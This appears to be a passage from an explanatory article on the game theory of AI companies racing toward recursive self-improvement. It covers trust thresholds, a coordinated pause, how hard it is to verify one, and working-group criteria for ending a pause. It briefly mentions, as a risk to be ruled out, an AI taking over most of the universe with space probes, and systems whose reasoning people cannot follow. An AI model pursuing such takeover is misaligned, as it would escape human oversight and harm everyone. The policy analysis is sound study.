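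The outcome in this version depends on trust. Starting always gives you −1/2, while holding back gives you −3/2 multiplied by the chance that the other player starts, so starting is better if you think that chance is above one third. If *r* were 10, you would have to think it was above 90%. People who believe RSI is extremely dangerous therefore have good reason to hold back even when they strongly distrust their rivals, unless they think their own attempt would be safer, a possibility the game doesn't model.

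The players may also disagree about *r*. A company that thinks the damage is 1/4 will start in either version of the game, and a more worried rival may then follow. Better evidence about the risk could therefore do as much as a treaty to prevent a race. Conitzer thinks the risks probably add up only partly, and he warns that real companies may never face a single decision like pressing a button. A clearly defined red line could help by turning a long series of small steps into one choice that everyone can see.

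### What a joint pause would need

Anthropic's main condition for slowing down is that the rest of the industry does so too. Brinsa recounts that in September 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow down. Conitzer notes that Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* encourages people to work out how to slow or pause the technology. In their letter, the employees go further and ask for coordination between countries. If only American companies stopped, Chinese ones could catch up.

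A condition like this makes sense in the second and fourth rows of Conitzer's table, where holding back alone is a disadvantage. It also makes a pause depend on verification, since each company has to know that the others have stopped. A company researcher told Field and colleagues that checking would be "a nightmare", and other interviewees feared that enforcement would need an unacceptable amount of surveillance.

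Inspection can work without being perfect. Suppose both players in the Prisoner's Dilemma have agreed to hold back, and *r* is 3/4. A player who secretly starts gains 1/4 if the other never finds out, but loses 1/2 if the other finds out and starts too. Cheating is therefore not worthwhile if the chance of discovery is above one third. With *r* at 0.6, the chance has to be above two thirds, so the less dangerous the players think RSI is, the better the inspectors need to be. This calculation assumes that discovery comes before the cheater has gained a decisive lead, which is less likely if research is moving very fast.

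A frontier training run is hard to hide because it needs a large data centre, a great deal of electricity and months of work. A software loop on chips that a company already owns is harder to inspect because it looks much like ordinary business from outside. The same agents can fix bugs for customers and improve a training method on the same day. To tell which work the agents were doing, inspectors would need to see their logs, which contain the secrets that Anthropic redacted from METR's report.

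An agreement could ban large training runs more easily than it could ban research. If it banned only the training runs, companies could keep improving their algorithms during the pause. If algorithmic efficiency kept tripling each year, after two years companies could train an equally capable model with one-ninth of the computing power. The first training run after the pause could therefore produce a very large jump in capability, which is one of the dangers a pause is supposed to prevent.

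The participants would also have to agree on when a pause should end. At the October event, run by the nonprofit FAR.AI, Conitzer joined a working group that tried to list the conditions under which going ahead with RSI would make sense. The organisers wanted specific, achievable conditions. One member refused to take part because he couldn't imagine a reasonable list, and the rest filled a spreadsheet. Their suggestions included fixing weaknesses in computer security, deeply understanding how to align more advanced systems, and making sure that an AI would not take over most of the universe with space probes.

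Conitzer's explanation is that the members were picturing different outcomes. Some imagined a stronger version of today's AI that is better at hacking and mathematics. Others imagined systems that control factories and robots but still reason in ways people can follow. A third group imagined systems whose thinking people can't understand at all. Better computer security might be enough for the first outcome but would do little about the third. Until governments and companies agree on which outcome they are preparing for, they could start a pause but would have no shared test for whether it was safe to end it.
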